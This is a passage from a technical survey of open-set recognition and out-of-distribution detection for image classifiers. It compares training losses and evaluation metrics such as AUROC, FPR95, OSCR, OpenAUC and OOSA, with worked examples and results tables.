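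This result conflicts with the view of Dhamija and colleagues that a background class is generally insufficient. Their illustration used letters that differ from most digits and a network with only two features per image, so putting all unknowns in one shared region may have been unusually restrictive. Wang and colleagues attributed the poor performance of Outlier Exposure on large datasets to the choice of outlier images. The images clearly matter, but so does the training loss, because one loss failed and another did not with identical images. A second type of network, a Swin transformer, gave a similar ranking on the middle ImageNet set. In these tests, however, the outliers resembled the unknown classes as well as the known ones, and a developer may have no such outliers.

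### Training losses without outliers

Many developers have no suitable outliers to train on, and can change only how the network learns the known classes. In a 2021 paper, *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues argued that this part of training was more important than most specialised methods. They found that AUROC for detecting unknown classes rises with accuracy on known ones, across different losses and types of network. By training an ordinary classifier better, they made it competitive with the specialised methods of the time. If accuracy on known classes is what matters, a new loss should help only as far as it improves that accuracy.

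Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, tested four losses on ResNet-18:

- Cross-entropy, the usual choice.
- Prototype loss, which applies cross-entropy to the distances between an image's features and one learned point per class, and also pulls the features towards the right point.
- Triplet loss, which requires an image to be closer to an image of its own class than to one of another class by some margin. If the squared distances are 0.5 and 1.2 and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.3.
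- Average-precision loss, which depends on how highly the network ranks the images of each class. If the two images of a class rank first and third, their precisions are 1 and 2/3, and the loss is one minus the average, or 0.17.

The table gives accuracy, near-OOD AUROC and far-OOD AUROC, in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.95 / 88.23 / 90.98 | 77.10 / 80.94 / 80.46 | 86.66 / 83.54 / 91.16 |
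| Prototype | 95.06 / 87.87 / 91.28 | 78.18 / 79.95 / 79.85 | 86.07 / 80.78 / 89.73 |
| Triplet | 93.56 / 88.85 / 92.25 | 69.00 / 76.95 / 80.50 | 68.12 / 74.44 / 84.70 |
| Average precision | 94.93 / 88.80 / 92.34 | 77.21 / 79.32 / 77.68 | 86.71 / 82.47 / 90.54 |

Cross-entropy is the most consistent of the four losses, and none of the others improves on it by more than about 1.4 points anywhere. Detection performance is only partly linked to accuracy. Triplet loss had by far the lowest accuracy on ImageNet-200 and the worst detection, as Vaze and colleagues would predict. But on CIFAR-10, triplet loss had the lowest accuracy and the best near-OOD AUROC. On CIFAR-100, prototype loss was the most accurate, but cross-entropy was better at near-OOD detection.

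These differences reflect the scores as well as the losses, because each loss was tested with its own score. Triplet loss used the distance to the nearest training image, and average-precision loss used the entropy of the softmax probabilities. For cross-entropy and prototype loss, Genç and colleagues chose between MSP and entropy using separate OOD images, which gave these two losses a small advantage. They did not test stronger scores such as energy.

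Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothOperator*, studied a smaller change to training, label smoothing. It replaces the target for the correct class with a slightly softer one. With three classes and a coefficient $\varepsilon$ of 0.3, the target (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1):

$$y' = (1-\varepsilon)\,y + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\,(1, \dots, 1)$$

This moves the targets of known images towards the uniform target that Outlier Exposure uses for outliers, which might make known images and outliers harder to separate. Results were mixed in experiments on fine-grained datasets of birds, aircraft and cars, each with an easy and a hard set of unknown classes. Three methods in the next table (SupCon, ConOSR and SpHOR) train features by drawing images towards their own class and spreading classes apart. The figures are percentages averaged over the three datasets, with MSP as the score.

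| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, easy unknowns | AUROC, hard unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | not given | 79.2 | 74.4 |
| SupCon without smoothing | not given | 79.5 | 73.6 |
| SupCon with smoothing | 81.3 | 81.8 | 74.1 |
| SpHOR without Mixup, with smoothing | 83.2 | 80.6 | 74.2 |
| ConOSR, with Mixup and smoothing | 84.8 | 84.0 | 76.4 |
| SpHOR, with Mixup and smoothing | 85.3 | 85.1 | 77.2 |

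Replacing cross-entropy with SupCon changed little by itself. Smoothing raised the AUROC by about 2.4 points on easy unknowns and 0.5 on hard ones, though it slightly lowered the AUROC on the hard aircraft and car sets. Mixup, which blends pairs of images, made a larger difference. Removing it from SpHOR lowered the AUROC by 4.6 points on easy unknowns and 3.0 on hard ones. This gain may not extend to images from other datasets, since Mixup made OOD detection worse in tests by Wang and colleagues.

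The two methods with the highest accuracy also had the highest AUROC, which fits the finding of Vaze and colleagues. However, SpHOR without Mixup was more accurate than SupCon with smoothing but worse on easy unknowns. Genç and colleagues changed the loss and kept the rest of training mostly the same, whereas SpHOR changes several parts at once, so its lead of almost 6 points over cross-entropy on easy unknowns may not contradict their results.

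Bahavan and colleagues also propose a different smoothing coefficient for each image. They prove that in these methods smoothing affects only how strongly an image moves towards its class, not how the images spread apart. Their method therefore smooths clear images more and ambiguous ones less:

$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{2\varepsilon}{1+e^{a u_i}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the right class, and $a$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $a = 4$, an image with probability 0.90 for the right class and 0.05 for the most probable wrong class has a coefficient of 0.39. If the wrong class's probability is instead 0.5 higher than the right class's, the coefficient is 0.05.

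The largest reported gain is a relative increase of 4.7%, from 64.5% to 67.5%, in the area under the OSCR curve for SupCon on hard aircraft classes. For SpHOR with MSP, the average AUROC rose by only 0.6 points on easy unknowns and 0.1 on hard ones. Each method was run three times, so differences this small could be due to chance.

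## How open-set behaviour is scored

An open-set system can make three kinds of mistake. It can accept an unknown input, reject a known one, or accept a known one and give it the wrong class. Many metrics depend on only some of these mistakes, and many improvements reduce only some of them. For example, Bahavan and colleagues point out that a new score for a trained network may separate known from unknown inputs better without making the classifier more accurate. They report accuracy on known classes, AUROC and the area under the OSCR curve.

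### Which inputs count as positive

Known inputs are the positive class here, as in Franc and colleagues' work, and a higher score means a more familiar input, as before. The true positive rate (TPR) is then the share of known inputs that the system accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unknown inputs that it accepts. *OpenAUC* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a score that is higher for unknown inputs, and some authors treat unknown inputs as the positive class.

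The choice of whether known or unknown inputs count as positive can change the reported figures a lot. Suppose the scores of known inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and those of unknown inputs between 0 and 1. AUROC is 95% under either convention, but the FPR at 95% TPR differs. If known inputs are positive, a threshold of 0.5 accepts 95% of them and half of the unknown inputs, so the FPR is 50%. If unknown inputs are positive, a threshold of 0.95 rejects 95% of them and 9.5% of known inputs, so the FPR is 9.5%.

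### Metrics of separation

Three common metrics measure only how well a score separates known from unknown inputs. For a random known input $x_k$ and a random unknown input $x_u$,

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_k) > s(x_u)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(s(x_k) = s(x_u)\big)$$

Because AUROC covers every threshold, it gives as much weight to thresholds that accept most unknown inputs as to thresholds that someone might use.

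The FPR at 95% TPR, or FPR95, describes a single threshold:

$$\text{FPR95} = P\big(s(x_u) \ge \theta_{95}\big), \qquad \text{where } P\big(s(x_k) \ge \theta_{95}\big) = 0.95$$

A developer can set the FPR95 threshold using only known inputs, but needs unknown inputs to measure the FPR. FPR95 is easy to interpret if rejecting 5% of known inputs is acceptable. It doesn't measure how well a system performs when it must accept 99% of known inputs, or when it can reject 20% of them.

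AUPR is the area under the curve that plots precision, the share of accepted inputs that are known, against recall, which is another name for the TPR:

$$\text{precision}(\theta) = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\text{TPR}(\theta)}{(1-\alpha)\,\text{TPR}(\theta) + \alpha\,\text{FPR}(\theta)}$$

Unlike the other two metrics, AUPR depends on the share $\alpha$ of unknown inputs. A random score has an AUPR of $1-\alpha$, so every detector gets a high AUPR on a test with few unknown inputs. In the synthetic example of Franc and colleagues, 25% of inputs are unknown. Three detectors with AUROCs of 88%, 86% and 76% have AUPRs of 96%, 95% and 92%, so the differences between them look much smaller in AUPR.

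Dhamija and colleagues object to summarising a precision-recall curve by its area, and illustrate this with algorithms from a display advertising contest. The algorithm with the largest area was not the best at almost any level of recall. Two others had equal areas, but one of them did not exceed 0.5 precision at any threshold. The objection applies to any area under a curve, including AUROC, although the contest data were not open-set.

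None of the three metrics depends on which known class the system chooses. If a skin classifier accepts every picture of a common condition, rejects every picture of a rare one and mislabels every picture it accepts, its AUROC is still 100%.

### The effect of the unknown share

Suppose a detector accepts 95% of known inputs and 20% of unknown ones. How much a user should trust an acceptance or a rejection depends on both these rates and the share of inputs that are unknown.

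| Unknown share | Unknown inputs among those accepted | Known inputs among those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.4% | 5.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 36.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 86.1% |

In the last row, 9,900 of the 10,000 pictures are known and 100 are unknown. The detector accepts 9,405 known and 20 unknown pictures, and rejects 495 known and 80 unknown ones. Almost every accepted picture is known, but about 86% of rejections are false alarms. The detector is still better than accepting everything if the loss for accepting an unknown picture is more than about six times the loss for rejecting a known one, because it rejects about 6.2 known pictures for every unknown one (495/80).

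AUROC and FPR95 would be the same in all three rows. In the last row, precision is 99.8% if known inputs are the positive class. If unknown inputs are the positive class, precision is the share of rejected inputs that are unknown, which is 13.9%. An AUPR figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which class is positive and what share of the inputs are unknown.

Benchmarks often contain a far larger share of unknown inputs than a system would meet in use. Franc and colleagues considered the share in their test data unrealistic (it was sometimes above one half) and chose metrics that do not depend on it. If a paper reports the TPR and FPR at a threshold, readers can put their own estimate of $\alpha$ into the formula for precision, which they cannot do with an AUPR.

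### Open-set F-score and normalised accuracy

The open-set F-score combines precision and recall over the known classes. Let $TP_i$ be the number of inputs from class $i$ that the system accepts and labels correctly, $FP_i$ the number of other inputs that it labels $i$, and $FN_i$ the number of inputs from class $i$ that it rejects or labels wrongly. In the version that pools all known classes,

$$P = \frac{\sum_i TP_i}{\sum_i (TP_i + FP_i)}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_i TP_i}{\sum_i (TP_i + FN_i)}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

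Another version averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them. Both versions depend on the threshold and on the number of unknown inputs in the test. Unlike AUROC, the F-score also depends on whether the system chooses the right class. But an unknown input affects the score only when the system accepts that input, which counts as a false positive for a known class. Wang, Xu and colleagues prove that a system can therefore reject no unknown inputs and still match the F-score of one that rejects many. The next table illustrates this with invented figures for 100 known and 20 unknown inputs.

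| | System that rejects all unknowns | System that rejects no unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Known, accepted and labelled correctly | 80 | 80 |
| Known, accepted and labelled wrongly | 20 | 0 |
| Known, rejected | 0 | 20 |
| Unknown, rejected | 20 | 0 |
| Unknown, accepted | 0 | 20 |
| F-score over the known classes | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both systems have 80 true positives, 20 false positives and 20 false negatives. The same problem affects Youden's index, which adds the true positive and true negative rates of the known classes and subtracts 1. An F-score that includes the unknown class in its average avoids the problem. Fang and colleagues used such a score to test AOSR, and the F-score of the unknown class would be 1 for one system in the table and 0 for the other.

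Normalised accuracy is a weighted average of accuracy on known and on unknown inputs. In experiments by Wang, Xu and colleagues, the threshold with the highest normalised accuracy rejected very few unknown inputs on two of the benchmarks. They see this as a fault in the metric, but whether it is one depends on the weight. A system that rarely receives unknown inputs should accept nearly everything if all mistakes are equally bad. The right weight is hard to choose because it depends on the share of inputs that are unknown, which the developer usually doesn't know.

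### The OSCR curve

The Open-Set Classification Rate (OSCR) curve combines classification with rejection. Dhamija and colleagues adapted it from a curve used in face recognition. Its vertical axis is the correct classification rate (CCR), the share of all known inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly, and its horizontal axis is the FPR. With $\hat{y}(x)$ for the predicted class and $y$ for the true one,

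$$\text{CCR}(\theta) = P\big(\hat{y}(x_k) = y \text{ and } s(x_k) \ge \theta\big), \qquad \text{FPR}(\theta) = P\big(s(x_u) \ge \theta\big)$$

The original definition uses softmax probabilities as scores, while van den Bergh and colleagues allow any score. At the lowest threshold, the system accepts everything, so the correct classification rate (CCR) equals ordinary accuracy. The proportion of unknown samples in the test set doesn't affect the curve, because one axis is calculated only from known samples and the other only from unknown samples.

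The OSCR curve also depends only on the order of the scores. Dhamija and colleagues demonstrated this by squaring the probabilities from an ensemble of networks. Squaring changes no decision if the threshold is squared too. The squared probabilities looked better on a plot of accuracy against confidence, but their OSCR curve was identical to the original.

### The area under the OSCR curve and OpenAUC

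To compare systems with a single number, researchers often use the area under the OSCR curve. A short derivation shows what the area means. As the threshold falls, the FPR rises by an equal step each time the system accepts another unknown input. The area is therefore the average height of the curve at the scores of the unknown inputs:

$$\text{area} = \mathbb{E}_{x_u}\big[\text{CCR}(s(x_u))\big] = P\big(\hat{y}(x_k) = y \text{ and } s(x_k) > s(x_u)\big) \quad \text{apart from ties}$$

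For example, suppose three known images score 5, 4 and 2, and the system mislabels the one that scores 4. Two unknown images score 3 and 1. At a threshold of 3, the system accepts and correctly labels one of the three known images. At a threshold of 1, it accepts and correctly labels two. The area is the average of 1/3 and 2/3, or 50%. Counting pairs also gives 50%, because three of the six pairs contain a correctly labelled known image that scores higher than the unknown one. AUROC is 5/6, or 83%, because it also counts the two pairs with the mislabelled image.

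The probability on the right is the formula for OpenAUC, the metric proposed by Wang, Xu and colleagues. For the same classifier and score, OpenAUC therefore equals the area under the OSCR curve, apart from ties. Wang, Xu and colleagues credit two earlier papers with calculating this area from histograms. They claim to have removed the assumption that the score comes from the classifier's own probabilities, and to have found the pairwise formula, which makes the metric easier to optimise. In their comparison of metrics, they mark the OSCR curve as lacking a single number, which applies to the curve but not to its area.

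OpenAUC and AUROC can rank systems in opposite orders. For example, system A might separate known from unknown inputs perfectly but label only half of the known ones correctly, while system B labels every known input correctly but has an AUROC of 0.75. System A then has the higher AUROC (1 against 0.75), but system B has the higher OpenAUC (0.75 against 0.5).

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
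| Accuracy on known classes | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| OpenAUC | 0.50 | 0.75 |

System A always scores a known input above an unknown one, but it labels known inputs correctly only half the time. System B always labels them correctly, so its OpenAUC equals its AUROC. System B is better for a user who needs both the label and a warning when an input is unknown, but system A is better for someone who only wants to find new classes, such as a biologist searching photographs for unrecorded species.

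Two models with the same accuracy and AUROC can have different OpenAUC. If accuracy and AUROC are both 80%, OpenAUC can be anywhere between 60% and 80%. It is 80% if every correctly labelled image scores above every unknown image and every mislabelled one scores below. It is 60% if the mislabelled images score highest, since the correctly labelled ones then outscore unknown images in only 75% of pairs. Accuracy multiplied by AUROC is 64% in both cases, so the product can't distinguish them.

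OpenAUC equals accuracy multiplied by the AUROC for separating correctly labelled known inputs from unknown ones. In the experiment by Cen and colleagues with MSP, these were 73.3% and 84.7%, which gives an OpenAUC of 62.1%. The scores of mislabelled known inputs have no effect, so rejecting them does not raise a system's OpenAUC. Yet *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) suggests that rejecting such inputs may be useful, because mislabelling them is likely to cause errors later. A user who wants a system to reject inputs it would mislabel needs another metric, such as the error rate among accepted inputs.

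The area under the curve can also be high for a system that fails at useful thresholds. When Dhamija and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained network on MNIST digits and Devanagari characters, it accepted and correctly labelled 90% of the digits at an FPR of 10%. The CCR cannot fall as the FPR rises, so the area must be at least 0.9 × 0.90, or 81%. But the CCR was only 7.8% at an FPR of 1%, and zero at 0.1%. With their objectosphere loss, the CCR was 96.6% at an FPR of 1%.

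Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They note that self-driving systems must catch nearly all unknown inputs, and suggest measuring only the part of the curve with a low FPR. They also prove a lower bound on rejection. If OpenAUC is $k$ and the threshold rejects a share $a$ of known inputs, the system rejects at least $1-(1-k)/a$ of the unknown ones. With $k = 0.9$ and $a = 0.2$, it rejects at least half of them. With the same $k$ and $a = 0.05$, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

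The pairwise formula for OpenAUC can also be turned into a training loss. The loss needs unknown inputs, so the method makes stand-ins by blending the features of different known classes. It had the highest average OpenAUC on five of six benchmarks, though on TinyImageNet its lead over a well-trained ordinary classifier was only 1.6 points (75.9% against 74.3%), with standard deviations of about 4 points.

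### Choosing a threshold without test unknowns

AUROC and OpenAUC can be computed without a threshold, but a working system needs one. Choosing it on the test set relies on labels that show which inputs are unknown, and a developer would not have those labels. A developer can instead set the threshold to accept 95% of a held-out sample of known inputs. This controls how many known inputs the system rejects, as long as later known inputs are similar to the sample, but not how many unknown inputs it accepts.

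To take acceptances into account, the developer needs stand-ins for the unknown inputs. *C2AE* (2019) uses a network that rebuilds an image from a compressed version and a class label. With the right label, the rebuilt image resembles the original. With a wrong label, the difference is larger, much as it is for an unknown image. If $p_u$ is the assumed unknown share, the probability of a mistake with a threshold $\tau$ on this difference is

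$$(1-p_u)\,P(\text{difference} > \tau \mid \text{right label}) + p_u\,P(\text{difference} < \tau \mid \text{wrong label})$$

The chosen threshold minimises this sum. Suppose a strict threshold rejects 5% of the images with right labels and accepts 20% of those with wrong labels, while a lenient one rejects 1% and accepts 50%. If $p_u$ is 0.5, the strict threshold is better because its sum is 12.5%, against 25.5% for the lenient one. If $p_u$ is 0.01, the lenient threshold is better, with 1.5% against 5.2%. In the experiments, the differences measured in training were close to those for real unknown classes at test time, but the method still needs an assumed value for $p_u$.

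Stand-ins can also help choose other settings. Dhamija and colleagues suggest training with half of the available outlier classes and testing on the other half, to find settings that work for outliers missing from training. Their loss needs two such settings, so this procedure makes training take more computation.

### Operational open-set accuracy

*Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2024) made the choice of threshold part of the metric. For operational open-set accuracy (OOSA), the developer must predict a threshold $\hat{\theta}$ from a validation set of known inputs and a surrogate set of unknown ones, then use that threshold on the test set. Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate the metric with an engineer who must estimate a system's accuracy before deploying it.

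According to van den Bergh and colleagues, OOSA gives equal weight to known and unknown samples. With half of the weight on each group,

$$\text{OOSA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{CCR}(\hat{\theta}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(1 - \text{FPR}(\hat{\theta})\big)$$

If every mistake has a loss of 1, the CCR is one minus the ID risk and the FPR is the OOD risk, so OOSA is one minus the α-risk at $\alpha = 0.5$. It therefore favours systems suited to settings where half the inputs are unknown. Suppose a system has a CCR of 85% and an FPR of 20%, while without a threshold it labels 88% of known inputs correctly and accepts every unknown one. OOSA is 82.5% with the threshold and 44% without it. If only 1% of inputs are unknown and the accuracy is weighted to match, it is 85.0% with the threshold and 87.1% without it, so accepting every input is better.

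OOSA also depends on how well the surrogates match the real unknown inputs. Suppose the scores in each group are evenly spread, from 2 to 10 for known inputs, which are all classified correctly, and from 0 to 4 for surrogates. The best threshold for these two groups is 4, which accepts 75% of known inputs and no surrogates. If the real unknown inputs score from 2 to 6, half of them pass this threshold, and OOSA is 62.5%. A threshold of 6 would have given 75%, but choosing it would have required access to the real unknown inputs.

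The supplement to *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* includes curves of open-set accuracy that mark both "oracle" and operational performance. Reporting both can show when a method separates inputs well but its best threshold is hard to predict, which AUROC and OpenAUC cannot show.

### Evidence that rankings change with the metric

Franc and colleagues compared six scores on six pairs of known and unknown datasets. The score with the highest AUROC never had the highest OSCR. They also measured selective risk, the error rate among accepted known inputs, with limits on the TPR and FPR. The next table gives results for five of the scores, with MNIST digits as the known classes and notMNIST, a set of letters, as the unknowns. MLS is the maximum logit, and KNN uses the distance to the nearest training images. The table gives selective risk for a TPR of 80% and an FPR of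 at most 8%.

| Score | AUROC | OSCR value | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.6% | 99.6% | 0.014% |
| MLS | 94.1% | 99.3% | 0.139% |
| ReAct | 96.2% | 99.1% | 0.637% |
| KNN | 97.6% | 99.1% | 0.041% |
| VIM | 98.3% | 99.0% | 0.193% |

Ranking the methods by AUROC almost exactly reverses their ranking by OSCR value. MSP has the lowest AUROC and the lowest selective risk, while ReAct ranks third by AUROC but has the highest selective risk. All the selective risks are below 1%, so the practical differences are small here.

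For their OSCR values, Franc and colleagues define the CCR as accuracy among accepted known inputs. The original definition is the share of all known inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly. If the system accepts half of the known inputs and labels 98% of those correctly, the CCR is 98% in their version and 49% in the original. The area under the original curve cannot exceed AUROC, but every OSCR value in the table does. The reversal was therefore measured with their version of the metric, and the original curve might give a different order.

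Rankings can also change along a single OSCR curve. The next table gives the CCR of networks that Dhamija and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with SVHN's house numbers as unknowns. All except the first were also trained on outliers from CIFAR-100.

| Training | FPR 0.01% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 1% | FPR 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 19.2% | 29.5% | 46.0% | 64.7% |
| Background class | 20.1% | 30.2% | 48.0% | 69.8% |
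| Entropic open-set | 10.7% | 23.4% | 42.8% | 62.1% |
| Objectosphere | 18.6% | 33.9% | 50.7% | 68.9% |
| Objectosphere, scaled score | 25.5% | 39.0% | 54.5% | 70.1% |

The background class does better than the unscaled objectosphere loss at the lowest and highest FPRs, and worse at the two in between. An FPR of 0.01% corresponds to only two or three of the 26,032 house numbers, so the first column is the least reliable. The last method, which multiplies the softmax probability by the length of the feature vector, is best at all four FPRs, so a user could prefer it without choosing among them.

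Averages over classes can also hide failures. *GHOST* (2025) warns that an algorithm with high overall accuracy may still fail on rare or difficult classes. If the CCR of one of ten equally common classes drops by 40 points, the overall CCR drops by only 4. Reporting the CCR for each class would reveal the drop, which is serious if the class is a dangerous skin condition.

### Ranking the decisions of one system

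*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes MPRisk, a score for choosing which decisions a person should check first when the system and its threshold are already fixed. MPRisk leaves every decision of the system unchanged, so it is not a metric for comparing detectors.

MPRisk starts from a probability $P_i(x)$ for each known class and a probability $P_0(x)$ that the input is unknown. These come from a model with an assumed unknown share, which was 0.5 in the experiments. The prior is "mixed" because known classes are separate points, while unknown ones form a continuous range of possible identities. The score is a weighted sum of four parts, with a weight of zero or more for each:

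- If the system accepts the input, the false-acceptance risk is $P_0(x)$.
- If it accepts the input as class $\hat{c}$, the misidentification risk is the sum of $P_j(x)$ over all other known classes $j$.
- If it rejects the input, the false-rejection risk is $1 - P_0(x)$.
- If it rejects the input, there is also a penalty $P_0(x)\,N_0(x)$, where $N_0(x)$ is close to 1 when the evidence fits many unknown identities and close to 0 when it points to a specific one.

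Suppose the system accepts a face as Anna's, with a probability of 0.7 that it is hers, 0.2 that it belongs to another known person and 0.1 that it is unknown. With equal weights, the score is 0.3, the probability that the decision is wrong. The penalty is for known faces that are too blurred to recognise. Such a face may have a $P_0$ of 0.95, so rejecting it looks safe. If its $N_0$ is 0.8, the penalty adds 0.76. For a sharp picture of a stranger with the same $P_0$ but an $N_0$ of 0.1, it adds 0.095.

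Erlygin and colleagues compare MPRisk with Holistic Uncertainty Estimation (HolUE), which measures how far the probabilities have moved from their starting values. They object that this distance does not always match the risk of a mistake. For example, suppose ten answers start out equally likely. If the evidence leaves two of them at 0.5 each, the distance is 1.61 and the best guess is wrong half the time. If it leaves one at 0.7 and spreads the rest evenly, the distance falls to 1.03, even though the best guess is now wrong just 30% of the time. HolUE corrects for such cases with a nonlinear model trained on validation data.

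The comparison uses the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). As a person removes the most uncertain decisions, the F-score of the remaining ones should rise. Plotting it against the share removed gives a curve, and

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area for the score} - \text{area for random removal}}{\text{area for perfect removal} - \text{area for random removal}}$$

A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than random, and a negative value is worse than random. The next table gives results for systems whose thresholds accept 10% or 20% of unknown inputs.

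| Score | Faces (IJB-C), 10% / 20% | Whales and dolphins, 10% / 20% | Yahoo Answers topics, 10% / 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.75 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.70 | 0.24 / 0.35 |
| HolUE | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 0.71 |
| MPRisk, equal weights | 0.44 / 0.31 | 0.76 / 0.70 | −0.15 / 0.27 |
| MPRisk, tuned weights | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.94 | 0.66 / 0.52 |

With tuned weights, MPRisk was best or tied for best at all 12 thresholds on four image and audio benchmarks. It did well on most of the five text benchmarks but was worse than HolUE on Yahoo Answers, where nearly all errors were rejections of known topics. Most of the gain came from tuning. On IJB-C at 20%, equal weights gave 0.31, while tuned weights gave 0.90 even without the penalty. Adding the penalty improved this by only 0.01. Tuning requires validation data with labelled errors, including accepted unknowns, so a developer with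 only known examples could not reproduce these results. A logistic regression with more features, trained on the same validation data, did slightly better than MPRisk in several tests.

### Which metric answers which question

The choice of metric depends on the practical question. Van den Bergh and colleagues rely mainly on OOSA and the area under the OSCR curve because these measure both classification and rejection. They also report accuracy and AUROC, which are easier to interpret.

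| Practical question | Metric |
|---|---|
| Does the score generally rank known inputs above unknown ones? | AUROC |
| How many unknown inputs pass if the system may reject 5% of known ones? | FPR95 |
| How many known inputs get the right label if at most 1% of unknown ones may pass? | CCR at an FPR of 1% |
| Which system is better at classification and rejection together, before anyone has chosen a threshold? | Area under the OSCR curve, or OpenAUC |
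| How accurate will the system be with a threshold chosen in advance? | OOSA, with weights that match the expected unknown share |
| How often is an accepted input unknown, or a rejected one known? | Precision for each decision, calculated from the TPR, the FPR and the expected unknown share |
| How often does the system mislabel the known inputs it accepts? | Selective risk at a stated TPR and FPR |
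| Which decisions should a person check first? | PRR, to compare uncertainty scores for the same system |

A skin clinic that expects 2% of its patients to have a rare condition can use AUROC to help narrow down the candidate scores. To decide whether to adopt the system, the clinic also needs the CCR and FPR at the threshold it will use, measured on rare conditions like those its patients have.
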